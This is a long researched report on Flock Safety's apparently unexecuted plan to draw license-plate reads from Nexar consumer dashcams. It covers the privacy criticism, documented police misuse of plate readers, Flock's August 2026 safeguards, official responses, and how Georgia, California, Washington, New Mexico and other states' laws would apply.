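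The petition is small, but it is the only known demand for a law aimed at this kind of plan. A consent rule would have ensured that drivers knew what their cameras were doing, but it would not have helped the owners of parked cars they passed, because nobody could practically ask those owners for consent.

The fullest argument against the plan came from Tim Cushing in Techdirt. He pointed out that individuals owned the cameras and kept them in their private vehicles, and that Flock's pitch included nothing about notifying them. He argued that any consent would therefore have come from a few more lines in a user agreement that was already too long. He also complained that Flock had not explained how the plan was legal.

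Cushing's point about consent is stronger than his point about legality, because drivers bought the cameras for a different purpose. His legal point is more of a challenge to Flock than an argument, since he doesn't name a law the plan would have broken, and a sales pitch would rarely include a legal analysis anyway. He also assumed that police departments "loved the proposal", but the attorney general's office is the only government body known to have received it, and there is no evidence of what anyone there thought.

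The Next Web compared the plan with a system from BusPatrol, a company that already puts cameras on school buses and shares their data with police. But BusPatrol installs its cameras for that work, whereas Nexar's customers bought theirs for their own use.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had made no known comment on the Nexar plan by 6 December 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, may also have been silent, but that is less certain. Their silence would be easy to explain, because Flock said the partnership never took effect, and six days after the presentation came out, it announced changes to its existing network that the groups had to answer. They also had a steady stream of cases in which an officer had already harmed someone.

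### The general case against plate networks

Critics of plate readers mainly object that the cameras build up records on people whom nobody suspects of a crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPRs)* (2026) describes police tracking vehicles "often without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing." Tom Bowman, policy counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that the cameras are now so common that police can reconstruct a person's daily life, including where they sleep, work and worship, according to Gioino's *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (2026).

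Most of the documented abuses are more personal than that. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) includes the case of a police officer in Lufkin, Texas, who faces 100 felony counts. He allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for a former girlfriend and her acquaintances, and his department then switched off all its Flock cameras. In another Texas case, a sheriff's deputy searched 83,000 cameras for a woman at the request of her abusive partner. She had allegedly had a medication abortion.

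Such searches are hard to spot because officers have often given almost no reason for them. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute found that just three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, found that more than 14% of the reasons in six months of search records consisted only of the word "investigation", with no case number.

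The database listed 197 incidents by September 2026. The Institute counts each officer separately and includes mistaken stops as well as deliberate misuse. Five of the entries come from one police department in Albany, Georgia. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Five Former Albany Police Department Officers* (2026) confirms the charges, but not any convictions. The total is tiny compared with the millions of searches that police run, but it is very likely an undercount, because an improper search can enter the database only if someone notices it. Senator Hawley wrote that the case of a Milwaukee officer accused of searching for his girlfriend's plate 124 times came to light only because a private citizen looked up his own plate on a public website.

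None of these cases is known to have involved a dashcam. But the Nexar plan would probably have made the same abuses more damaging, because a dashcam could have shown an officer where an ex-girlfriend parked at night after she moved.

### Flock's defense

Flock defends its network mainly by pointing to the crimes it helps solve. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Gioino that it helps every day with cases that "would otherwise go unsolved", from missing children to murders. By its own count, Flock has aided roughly 1 million police investigations and helped find around 10,000 missing people (Solender 2026, *Scoop*), though "aided" could cover anything from identifying a killer to ruling out one car.

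Individual cases are better evidence. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, investigators had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates, but no plate number. Providence police searched 30 days of reads from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. They got the plate number from the reads and learned that the car was a rental. Investigators traced the gunman to a storage unit in New Hampshire less than a week after the shooting.

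That case supports having plate readers, but it doesn't show that police need 350,000 more in rideshare cars, because Flock already had cameras on enough of the suspect's routes. The Nexar plan would have helped most where fixed readers are sparse or a wanted car stays parked. Flock hasn't published an estimate of how many more cases the plan would have solved.

Langley had been less conciliatory a few months earlier. *Flock CEO Goes Ballistic on Critics* (Stanley, 2026) describes a December 2025 email in which he told police that Flock and its customers were "under coordinated attack" by groups that wanted to "normalize lawlessness". He also accused activists of turning the public records process into a weapon. Several months later, a records request brought the presentation to light. Jim Williams, the police chief in Staunton, Virginia, replied to Langley's email that he didn't feel under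 attack. He said residents were asking legitimate questions and called it "democracy in action" (Stanley, 2026).

### The changes of 13 August

Flock announced new safeguards on 13 August 2026, six days after the presentation came out. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that the safeguards were meant to address privacy concerns and police abuse, and didn't mention the Nexar plan. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the Washington Post had recently found nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras.

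Besides cutting the standard retention period from 30 days to seven, Flock said it would require officers to enter a code from their department's records system that ties each search to a case. Officers can override this requirement in an emergency, but Flock's system flags the search for review. An audit tool looks for abnormal searches and locks out the user until the department has investigated. Departments can also limit the types of offense for which outside agencies may search their data, so a city could block searches for immigration enforcement. Langley said that many optional safeguards would become mandatory by 1 January 2027.

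The retention period isn't one of the mandatory parts. Bowman called it "just a recommendation", and Langley agreed that each community would choose its own. Contracts can differ a lot from the standard. The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found one agreement that lets Flock keep data for five years, and another clause that lets it use data for any purpose.

Chad Marlow, a senior policy counsel, answered the announcement point by point in the ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. He thought keeping data for seven days might be "a step in the right direction", though the ACLU recommends 48 hours. He worried about Evidence Mode, which preserves data for active cases. He would see it as an improvement if it keeps only the sightings that police identify as possible evidence, but Flock could store more data than before if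 it keeps everything that a search touches.

Marlow was more skeptical about the search controls because Flock had tried similar ones. In June 2025 it introduced a tool that was supposed to block improper searches, but officers soon found that it accepted "hehehe" as a reason. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable answers. The new case codes should be harder to fake if Flock's software checks them against real cases, but an officer could still enter the number of an unrelated case.

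He also argued that nobody outside Flock can tell whether the audit tool catches 95% of abusers or 5%, because nobody knows how many there are. He is right, and his point undermines Flock's claim that the recent arrests prove the tool works. But the tool does catch some people. Savannah's police department fired six employees in August after Flock's audit function revealed their searches. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that audits had led to criminal charges elsewhere in Georgia.

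Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice dismissed the whole package as "window dressing". In his view, officers should have to get a warrant from a judge before searching, rather than decide for themselves when to search. Flock could address that objection in its software only by refusing to run searches without a warrant.

### Whether the changes would have covered dashcams

The changes concern how police search Flock's system and how customers manage their data. Judging by how Flock describes its system, some would also have applied to plate reads from Nexar dashcams if the plan had gone ahead, as the table shows.

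| Change | Likely effect on plate reads from dashcams |
|---|---|
| Case code for each search | Would apply, because police would search dashcam reads through Flock |
| Lockout after abnormal searches | Would apply, for the same reason |
| Seven-day retention | Would depend on whether Nexar or Flock set the period, and what they chose |
| Limits by type of offense | Would depend on Nexar or Flock choosing to set them |

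If the dashcams had produced 375 million to 1.5 billion license plate reads a month, police could have searched about that many at any time with 30-day retention, but only about 88 million to 350 million with seven-day retention.

Langley says retention periods are for local communities to decide. A city council can vote on how long its police department keeps data, but it would have had no vote on data from an Uber driver's dashcam. The changes don't address where plate reads come from. Flock didn't promise to tell the owners of private cameras if it used them, to ask for their consent, or to stay away from consumer dashcams. The changes also could not have protected the raw footage on Nexar's servers, which police searching through Flock would never have needed to see.

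### Georgia officials

The office of Georgia's attorney general, Chris Carr, received the pitch and, according to The Next Web, released it in response to a public records request. The office is not known to have done anything else with it. Carr and his staff had made no known public comment on the Nexar plan by 6 December 2026. It is unclear whether anyone in the office met Flock to discuss it, asked about drivers' consent, or showed interest in buying access.

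Carr has commented repeatedly on plate readers in general. In February 2026 he led 18 other states in a court brief that defended police access to them, WSB-TV reported. In an April opinion article, *Using technology like license plate readers to fight crimes protects Georgians*, Carr (2026) listed cases in which the readers had helped. In one, police in Cobb County found an 87-year-old man with dementia by tracking his car. Carr also argued that Georgia already limits how long agencies keep the data and penalizes misuse.

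In that article, written eight months after the pitch, Carr described readers "positioned along public roadways" and didn't mention dashcams or other moving readers. We therefore can't tell from his support for the existing technology whether he would have supported this extension of it. He called a plate read "a momentary piece of data", which is a fair description of a single read, but adding 350,000 moving cameras would have meant recording the same car many more times. He was also running for governor in a Republican primary, which gave him a reason to stress crime.

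On 25 August, 18 days after the presentation came out, two senior Republican state senators in Georgia called for more oversight of plate readers, but for reasons other than the presentation. Homan (2026), in *GOP lawmakers call for more oversight of license plate cameras*, reported that John Albers, who chairs the senate's public safety committee, was forming a task force with the state's sheriffs and police chiefs. Larry Walker, the senate's president pro tempore, wrote to the same groups about stalking, misidentification and unjustified arrests. The state bureau of investigation had counted at least 14 people arrested and charged that year with misusing plate data.

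In the opinion article *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, Albers supported keeping the cameras, calling plate readers "valuable tools" and writing that agencies and Flock were already responding to the problems. Christopher Bruce of the ACLU of Georgia wanted laws requiring cities with Flock contracts to disclose how they use the data and any misuse of it. Such laws would not have covered the Nexar plan, because the contract would have been between two private companies. The public learned of the plan only because Flock pitched it to a government office that had to answer records requests.

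By September, both candidates for governor supported new safeguards, and leaders of both parties promised to act in the 2027 session. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution listed their ideas, which included shorter data retention, regular audits and limits on sharing data with other states. None of the listed ideas concerned private dashcams. The Republican candidate, Rick Jackson, said he was working on a plan with Carr, whose office had received Flock's pitch.

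The Nexar plan could have more than doubled the number of cameras reading license plates in Georgia. The newspaper reported that the state had nearly 10,000 plate readers, and a share of the 350,000 devices proportional to Georgia's population would have added about 11,500. Legislators who wanted to know how large the network might become would have had good reason to ask about those devices.

Other states went further than Georgia on fixed readers. Texas governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from funding Flock cameras, and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro backed a bill to ban them. Both states had joined Carr's brief in February. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, described governments "scrambling to police" cameras they had hurried to install. None of these moves is known to have been a response to the Nexar plan.

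### Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation of Flock on 26 August. In a letter to Langley, which his office published, he wrote that the company's valuation created "enormous pressure to find new commercial applications" for its data. Hawley cited misuse by police and the case of a Florida woman who spent 13 days in jail because investigators had the wrong car. He did not cite the Nexar plan, which had been public for 19 days and would have been an obvious example of Flock looking for ways to expand.

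Neither the letter nor its annex of questions mentions dashcams, Nexar, Uber or Lyft. The annex is nearly identical to the one in Hawley (2026), a letter to Flock's competitor Axon. A few of the questions come close to asking about the plan. Hawley asked for the name of any outside source whose data the company links to its own. Flock could truthfully leave out Nexar if the partnership never took effect. He also requested documents about data "other than license plate images" that the company collects or licenses. That request probably wouldn't cover plate reads from dashcams, but it might cover Flock's trial access to Nexar's blurred images, depending on whether a trial counts as a license.

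Hawley did ask whether the company had ever evaluated or tested data from a security breach. That question fits a different Flock project, a tool for using leaked data to link plates to named people. 404 Media had reported on that project too, and Flock had also abandoned it. So Hawley was willing to ask about products that never launched. He may have left out the dashcams because his staff hadn't noticed the story or thought it less important.

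Flock's spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, told Solender that the company would respond "directly to the questions raised" and looked forward to working with Hawley. The answers were due on 8 September, but none had become public by 6 December, and it is unclear whether Flock sent any. Hawley could not enforce the request without a subpoena, which would have required support from the subcommittee's Democrats.

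In early September, Hawley widened the investigation and wrote to Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada as well, Sanders (2026) reported in *Hawley expands investigation of companies operating public camera networks*. His subcommittee held a hearing on 23 September, but Langley and the heads of the other three companies declined to testify, so senators could not ask Langley about Nexar in public.

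The witnesses who did appear discussed plate readers and similar surveillance in general, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice presented a model law that would require officials to get a warrant, in most cases, before looking at someone's past locations. This proposal would have limited the Nexar plan more than any other at the hearing, because it restricts what the government may search, regardless of who owns the camera. Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer who makes videos about surveillance, wanted independent security tests for companies that sell surveillance to the government. After the September 2025 breach, Nexar would have been a good candidate for such tests, but the rule would have applied to it only if it also covered vendors' suppliers.

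Members of the House had introduced at least four bills by then. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, proposed to bar the use of federal funds for plate cameras or their data, except for tolls and border security. His bill would not have stopped a private deal between Flock and Nexar, or kept a city from paying for access with its own money. It might have kept most federal agencies from buying dashcam reads, if it defined cameras broadly enough. Because of the border security exception, it would not have addressed one of Coleman's main concerns, that Customs and Border Protection might get the data.

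The other three bills would also have affected the plan only at the edges:

- Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, would ban federal agencies from buying or operating systems that track people through plate readers.
- Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would withhold some transportation money from states that don't ban plate readers, with exceptions for tolls, stolen vehicles and missing people.
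- Keith Self, a Texas Republican, would require a warrant, except in emergencies, before federal agencies use data from state or local Flock cameras. A dashcam that belongs to an Uber driver might not count as either.

Krishnamoorthi's bill would probably have had the widest effect, because a state ban could cover moving readers as well as fixed ones. But the bill's exceptions cover two of the most common uses of a hot list, so a state might still have been able to let police use dashcams to look for stolen cars.

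### Regulators

As of 6 December 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and rideshare regulators had taken no publicly known action on the Nexar plan. A private inquiry is still possible, since the FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential.

Wyden and Krishnamoorthi complained to the FTC about Flock in November 2025, three months after the pitch. Biometric Update reported that they had asked the agency to hold the company responsible for "negligent cybersecurity practices". They were worried that hackers and foreign spies could get into Flock's existing data.

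Regulators had weaker grounds to act on the Nexar plan. The FTC could have examined Nexar's promises to customers about police access, but there is no evidence that Nexar broke them by sending plate reads to Flock. State and city agencies license rideshare companies, but neither Uber nor Lyft is known to have taken part. To find out whether their drivers' cameras had ever read a plate for Flock, these agencies would have had to start by questioning Nexar, which they don't normally regulate.

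## Whether the law would have allowed the plan

The Nexar plan would probably have been legal in Georgia in August 2025, when Flock wrote the presentation, if Nexar had clearly asked its customers first. Federal law did not ban private plate readers, Georgia's statute regulated only law enforcement agencies, and courts had mostly let police search plate reads without a warrant. Without clear consent, Nexar would have risked a federal consumer-protection case. The plan would have faced greater legal obstacles in Arkansas, which bans most private plate reading, and would now face them in Washington, where police need a warrant for privately held reads. No court is known to have ruled on plate reads from consumer dashcams, so these conclusions are based on laws and rulings about other cameras.

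### Collecting plates from a private car

The car site Jalopnik claimed on 28 September 2026 that no federal law prevents such a plan, which is correct for the collection of plate numbers. The National Law Review confirms that no comprehensive federal statute covers plate readers. Live Science's opinion article *Cameras have quietly appeared in thousands of US cities* adds that the US has no equivalent of the European Union's data protection law to limit the sale or sharing of location data. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricts who can get an owner's name from state motor vehicle records, but it doesn't stop anyone from photographing a plate. Jalopnik's claim is too broad if it also covers selling the scans, because federal law forbids companies to mislead their customers.

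States can go further, but a state ban might conflict with the First Amendment. Plate-reader companies argue that a plate number visible on a public street is information, and that the right to free speech covers collecting and selling it. They rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions.

DRN, which collects plate reads from repossession agents' cars, made this argument in 2014, when it and its partner Vigilant Solutions sued Utah and Arkansas over their bans on most private plate reading. Utah relaxed its law, and the suit there ended without a ruling on speech. The Arkansas suit reached the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Judge Colloton, writing for the court in 2015, cited *Sorrell* and accepted that the companies' work was "arguably affected with a constitutional interest".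 But the court dismissed the case without deciding whether reading plates is protected speech, because the companies had sued the governor and the attorney general, who don't enforce the law. Only private people enforce it, by suing for damages.

The Arkansas law stopped DRN's work there anyway. According to the companies' complaint, DRN had sold three camera kits to businesses operating in the state, and police had used the data. DRN's affiliates switched the cameras off after the ban took effect in August 2013. Arkansas Statutes still lists the ban, with exceptions for police, parking enforcement and others, but none clearly fits a rideshare driver. Anyone the ban protects can claim actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater. The ban applies to individuals as well as companies, so a plaintiff might have sued an Uber driver who didn't know the dashcam was scanning plates.

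California lets private companies read license plates. A 2015 state law, SB 34, requires anyone who operates a plate-reader system to keep the data reasonably secure and publish a policy on how they use it. A company that does both faces few other limits, according to *California Court Clarifies Standing Under the State’s ALPR Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Coblentz.

That analysis covers *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*, a suit over DRN's database of more than nine billion plate images. (Some reports wrongly describe these as nine billion plates, which would be roughly 30 times the number of vehicles registered in the US.) Guillermo Mata sued on behalf of everyone in California whose plate data DRN had collected. On 20 July 2026 a state appeals court ruled that he could not sue without showing actual harm, according to McGuireWoods' *California Court Rules Automated License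 Plate Recognition Law Requires Actual Harm* (2026). Katten's *ALPR Update* (2026) quotes the court's finding that Mata had shown only "his own subjective belief that his privacy has been invaded".

In February, however, another panel had let a customer sue a parking garage that read license plates without a publicly available policy. The court in that case, *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*, treated the lack of a policy as a harm in itself, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Court Finds Harm in Collection and Use of License Plate Information*. In May, the state's supreme court declined to review the decision. By then the ruling had set off a wave of lawsuits against shopping malls, hotels and other businesses, McGuireWoods' *California’s Automated License Plate Recognition Law Draws Increased Litigation Exposure* (2026) reported.

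Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print* (2026) describes the two rulings as a split between appeals courts. They conflict on what counts as harm, but the facts also differ, because DRN had adopted a policy in 2015 and the garage allegedly had none. Together, the rulings would have given Nexar and Flock a strong reason to publish a policy. The statute sets minimum damages of $2,500, so a class of 100,000 drivers could have claimed $250 million.

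Publishing a policy would also have made it harder to keep the plan quiet in California. Nexar might have argued that the duty to publish was Flock's, since the law defines a plate-reader system as a searchable database rather than a camera, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Drivers suing Flock in California allege in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Flock both owns the cameras and runs the database. Under the Nexar plan, Flock would have run only the database, but that may have been enough to make it responsible.

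The California Supreme Court could still change the answer. In September 2026 the ACLU's California affiliates and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked it to review *Mata*. They argue that mass collection is the harm SB 34 was meant to prevent (King, 2026, *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*). It is unclear whether the court has agreed to hear the case. If it accepts the groups' argument, every driver whose plate a dashcam recorded could have grounds to sue over a missing or defective policy.

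### Selling the reads

Nexar's main risk under federal law would have been that the plan went against what its customers expected. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used it against a company that sold data from its customers' cars.

In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar of selling precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without properly telling the drivers. Insurers could use the data to set their rates. The FTC said GM used a misleading enrollment process to sign customers up for a feature called Smart Driver, and did not clearly disclose that the feature collected this data. In a letter about the settlement, the FTC said the violation was collecting the data without first getting "affirmative express consent", and then using and disclosing it.

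The FTC finalized its settlement order with GM in January 2026. The order bars GM from sharing location or driving data with consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' consent and give them more control over their data, according to CBT News' *FTC bans GM from selling driver data amid privacy violations*.

The Nexar plan resembles the GM case because Nexar too would have sold data from a product that customers bought for another purpose. Nexar's privacy policy treats customers as having accepted a change once a notice period ends, which falls well short of affirmative express consent.

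The FTC would have had an even easier time arguing deception than it did in the GM case, where it relied mainly on what the company had failed to make clear. Nexar had promised not to share information with police voluntarily, and the plan would have been very hard to reconcile with that promise.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because GM sold data about its own customers' driving, while most plate reads would have been about other people's cars. But if the reads identified the dashcam, they would also have shown its driver's route, which is close to what GM sold. Nexar could have reduced this risk by removing each camera's identifier before passing on the reads.

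The owners of cars that the dashcams passed would have had a much weaker claim. Nexar had made them no promises, so the FTC could not easily have called the practice deceptive toward them. It could have tried to show that the practice was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Motorists can't avoid passing Ubers, but Flock would have cited solved crimes as a benefit. The FTC would also have needed to show an injury beyond the collection itself, and Mata had the same difficulty in California.

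The FTC case also shows how Nexar could have greatly reduced the plan's legal risk. It could have withdrawn its promises about police and asked each customer a plain question in its app, such as whether police could search the plates their camera recorded. Many drivers would probably have said no or ignored the question, leaving Flock with far fewer than 350,000 cameras. Nexar could also have contested the FTC's theory, since GM's settlement isn't a court ruling, but it depends on drivers' trust and would have had little to gain.

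### Police searches

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, so it would not normally apply to plate collection by a private company like Nexar. A defendant might have argued that Nexar was working for the police, especially if its cameras had checked plates against police hot lists. A dispute over an officer's search of the stored plate records is more likely.

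The leading case is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant, with 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search, and that police generally need a warrant for such records even when a private company holds them. But it said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

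A plate-reader network is made up of cameras, but police can use it much as the FBI used the phone records in *Carpenter*, to reconstruct where someone went weeks ago. Under that ruling, Flock could not have defended warrantless searches on the ground alone that Nexar's data was in private hands. Flock would have had a better argument that Nexar was selling its data willingly, whereas the government had forced the phone companies to hand theirs over. *Carpenter* did not settle whether that difference matters.

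The main case testing how *Carpenter* applies to Flock's cameras is *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, the Institute for Justice's suit in Virginia. The judge let the case proceed in February 2025, but on 27 January 2026 he granted Norfolk summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. He found that the city's cameras do not capture the whole of people's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026).

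The judge left open the possibility that surveillance by a bigger network could go too far. On whether Norfolk's surveillance had done so, he wrote that the answer was "not today", the local broadcaster WHRO (2026) reported. The cameras had photographed the plaintiff Lee Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months, or about 3.5 times a day, compared with 101 location points a day in *Carpenter*.

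The two plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, and their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), set out the case in *Opening Brief of Appellants* on 13 April. A week later several groups filed supporting briefs, including one by EPIC (2026) and another by the EFF and ACLU, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). According to a summary in Stop Flock's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), the EFF and ACLU brief challenges the judge's view that 176 cameras were too few to track the whole of a person's movements.

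Those filings are the latest confirmed steps in the appeal, but the court may have ruled since. An October article is titled *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026). The title does not name the court, so the ruling could be in the Norfolk appeal or a different case. Even a Fourth Circuit ruling would not bind courts in Georgia, which is in another circuit.

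Adding the Nexar dashcams would have increased the total number of plate reads in Norfolk by only about 3%. A share proportional to the city's population would be about 240 dashcams, more than the 176 fixed readers, but each would have made only 140 scans a day. Schmidt's 475 sightings would have become about 490. On that count alone, the judge would probably have reached the same result.

The locations of those extra sightings might have mattered more. A dashcam could have recorded Schmidt's car outside a friend's house overnight or in a clinic's parking lot. The plaintiffs could have used a few such sightings to argue that the network exposed their private lives, even if it missed most of their trips.

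Flock would also have lost part of its usual legal defense, because it could not have relied as confidently on rulings about fixed readers once many of its cameras moved. After the Norfolk ruling, its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said in a press release that more than 30 courts had found that using "fixed‑location" readers was not a Fourth Amendment search (GlobeNewswire, *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology*, 2026). In the same release, Flock contrasted a fixed reader, which records a car at one moment, with technology that tracks people continuously. Flock could still have argued that a dashcam also records a car at one moment.

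Challenges under state constitutions have not done better so far. On 2 October 2026 a California judge dismissed a suit over San Jose's warrantless searches of data from more than 500 readers (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). The judge followed an earlier state ruling that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. That reasoning would apply equally to a plate that an Uber's dashcam reads there. The plaintiffs can appeal, and a separate federal suit against the city continues.

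### Which state laws cover private mobile readers

State laws differ widely on whether they cover mobile, privately owned plate readers. The Washington and New Mexico laws in the table date from 2026, so neither would have stopped the plan when Flock pitched it.

| State | Covers privately owned mobile readers? | Effect on the Nexar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | No | No limit on collecting or selling the reads |
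| California | Yes | Legal with a public policy and reasonable security |
| New Hampshire | Unclear | Either a ban or no limit |
| Washington, since March 2026 | Yes, for police access to their data | Police need a warrant and can't buy the reads |
| New Mexico, since July 2026 | Probably | Limits on selling and sharing, including with Flock |
| Arkansas | Yes | Probably a ban |

Georgia's law is the most permissive of these for private companies. Georgia Code's *Prohibition on Law Enforcement Retaining License Plate Data* (2022) regulates data that law enforcement agencies collect, and lets agencies share it with each other. The 2026 version, Georgia Statutes' *Prohibition on law enforcement retaining license plate data* (2026), has the same definitions. Agencies must normally destroy the data within 30 months, about 30 times as long as Flock's default at the time of the pitch. Attorney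 General Carr was referring to this limit when he argued that Georgia already restricts how long agencies keep plate data.

Even that limit might not have applied to reads that stayed on Flock's or Nexar's servers until an officer searched them. Georgia makes it a crime to obtain plate data "of a law enforcement agency" for anything other than a law enforcement purpose, which leaves a similar gap. An officer who used dashcam reads to follow an ex-girlfriend could have argued that the data belonged to Nexar, though prosecutors might have found another charge.

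New Hampshire's restrictions on plate readers might not apply to a dashcam in a Lyft. New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* allows only law enforcement officers to use plate readers and requires them to delete most reads within three minutes. But another section, New Hampshire General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device*, defines a reader as a device that a law enforcement officer operates from a vehicle. Read literally, this definition excludes a Lyft driver's dashcam.

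New Hampshire legislators seem to have noticed the problem. A bill, New Hampshire General Court's *NH SB310* (2022), would have added a separate section on private use, but the current statute doesn't include the bill's changes. If the narrow reading is right, police would have to delete their own reads within three minutes but could search weeks of Nexar's reads. The law was due to expire in January 2027, but legislators canceled the expiry in May 2026 with New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026).

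Washington's law deals most directly with the technology in the Nexar plan. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), or SB 6002, excludes ordinary dashcam video from its definition of plate-reader data unless software turns the video into readable plate numbers or makes it searchable by vehicle to track someone. Legislators may have been thinking of police dashcams, since the clause also mentions body cameras, but the wording covers any dashcam. The nonprofit MRSC describes plate readers more narrowly than the law does, as cameras on poles or in agency vehicles.

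SB 6002 prohibits state and local agencies from buying plate data and requires them to get a warrant based on probable cause before obtaining privately held data. It doesn't stop private companies from reading plates. A detective with a warrant could still get the reads for a particular car, but officers could not run routine searches of Nexar's data. Alerts from a hot list would be nearly impossible because police would need the warrant before the dashcam recorded the car.

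Washington also bars plate-reader vendors from giving unauthorized agencies or companies access to plate data. Flock is clearly a vendor, but Nexar might not be, since SB 6002 doesn't define "vendor". Flock probably could not have offered dashcam reads from Seattle to police in Georgia, because they would likely count as unauthorized. Deliberately sharing data in violation of the law is a crime, and people injured by the violation can sue.

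SB 6002 also prohibits agencies from collecting plate data at schools, places of worship, courts, food banks and certain health clinics. Rideshare cars drop people off at all of these places. The prohibition applies only to agencies, so a private dashcam could still read plates in a clinic's parking lot. The warrant requirement would then be the main protection for the people parked there.

New Mexico's *Driver Privacy and Safety Act*, or SB 40, expressly covers readers that belong to someone other than the police, but only if the device can compare what it records with law enforcement databases. Nexar could have argued that its dashcam only reads the plate and that Flock's servers do the comparing. A court might reject that argument because the comparison would be the system's purpose.

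If the law does apply, it would complicate Flock's role as the go-between. Anyone who owns a reader or has access to its data may not sell that data outside law enforcement. An exception lets them share it with their own plate-reader vendor, but only so that the vendor can provide them with a service. Nexar would have been selling data to Flock rather than buying a service from it, so the exception probably would not have applied. It might have applied if Nexar had become a Flock customer, as businesses and homeowners' associations are.

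The law also requires the "express consent of the private entity", or a court order, before anyone sells or shares privately captured data. If the private entity is Nexar, this requirement adds little restriction. If it is the driver, who owns the camera, Nexar would need the kind of explicit agreement that the FTC wanted GM to get. An intentional violation can cost $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater.

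An earlier draft, which the New Mexico Legislature (2026) published before the session, would have required police to get a court order to buy or use any privately captured plate reads, much as in Washington. The final law drops that requirement, so consent is enough.

A national system would still have been possible despite these differences. Nexar's cameras log their positions, so Nexar could have switched off plate reading in Arkansas and withheld reads made in Washington from routine police searches. But it would have had to keep track of every state's rules and decide which applied when a driver crossed a state line mid-trip.

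### Bills in late 2026

California adopted no new limits in 2026. CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows*, published on 3 September 2026, reported that the legislature had failed five times to regulate Flock's cameras. For now, California law would allow the Nexar plan if there were a published policy.

None of the four House bills on plate readers is known to have passed by 6 December. Self's bill is the closest to Washington's warrant rule, but it would not bind state or local police.

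Georgia legislators' next chance to cover private dashcams is the 2027 session. They could extend the existing statute to any plate data that police search, whoever collected it, or copy Washington's warrant requirement for privately held plate reads. Either change would apply to police rather than to drivers or dashcam companies, so it would be less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a ban like the one in Arkansas.

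## Whether the plan was dropped

Flock says it never carried out the Nexar plan, and no published evidence contradicts that. But neither Flock nor Nexar has announced that the plan is over or promised not to revive it. Flock did announce the end of two other disputed projects, an integration with the doorbell-camera company Ring and the use of hacked data in a police search tool.

### The statements in order

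| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, day unknown | Flock, to the Georgia attorney general's office | A "Nexar partnership" with 350,000 devices is part of the network |
| 27 August 2025 | Two anonymous sources, to 404 Media | An integration is in its early stages |
| 27 August 2025 | Flock, to 404 Media | It is exploring a relationship and has no product with Nexar |
| September 2025 | Nexar's chief technology officer | Flock has access to blurred data for a "partnership evaluation" |
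| September 2025 | Flock | The companies have no integration |
| 7 August 2026 | Flock, to 404 Media | It never executed the partnership |

Flock gave the attorney general's office and 404 Media accounts in the same month that are hard to reconcile. Its account to the office could reasonably be taken to mean that police could already search the dashcams, while its email to 404 Media implied that the companies were still talking.

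Flock had a reason to exaggerate the project to a state law enforcement office, since a bigger network is a selling point, and to play it down to a news site, since the plan was likely to anger drivers. The other evidence fits the email better. The two anonymous sources also described early work, and they were probably not repeating an agreed company line, because they were talking to the press without permission. The following month, Nexar described an evaluation using blurred data, which also fits the email better.

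There is no sign that Flock ever went back to the attorney general's office to say that the partnership had come to nothing.

### What "never executed" rules out

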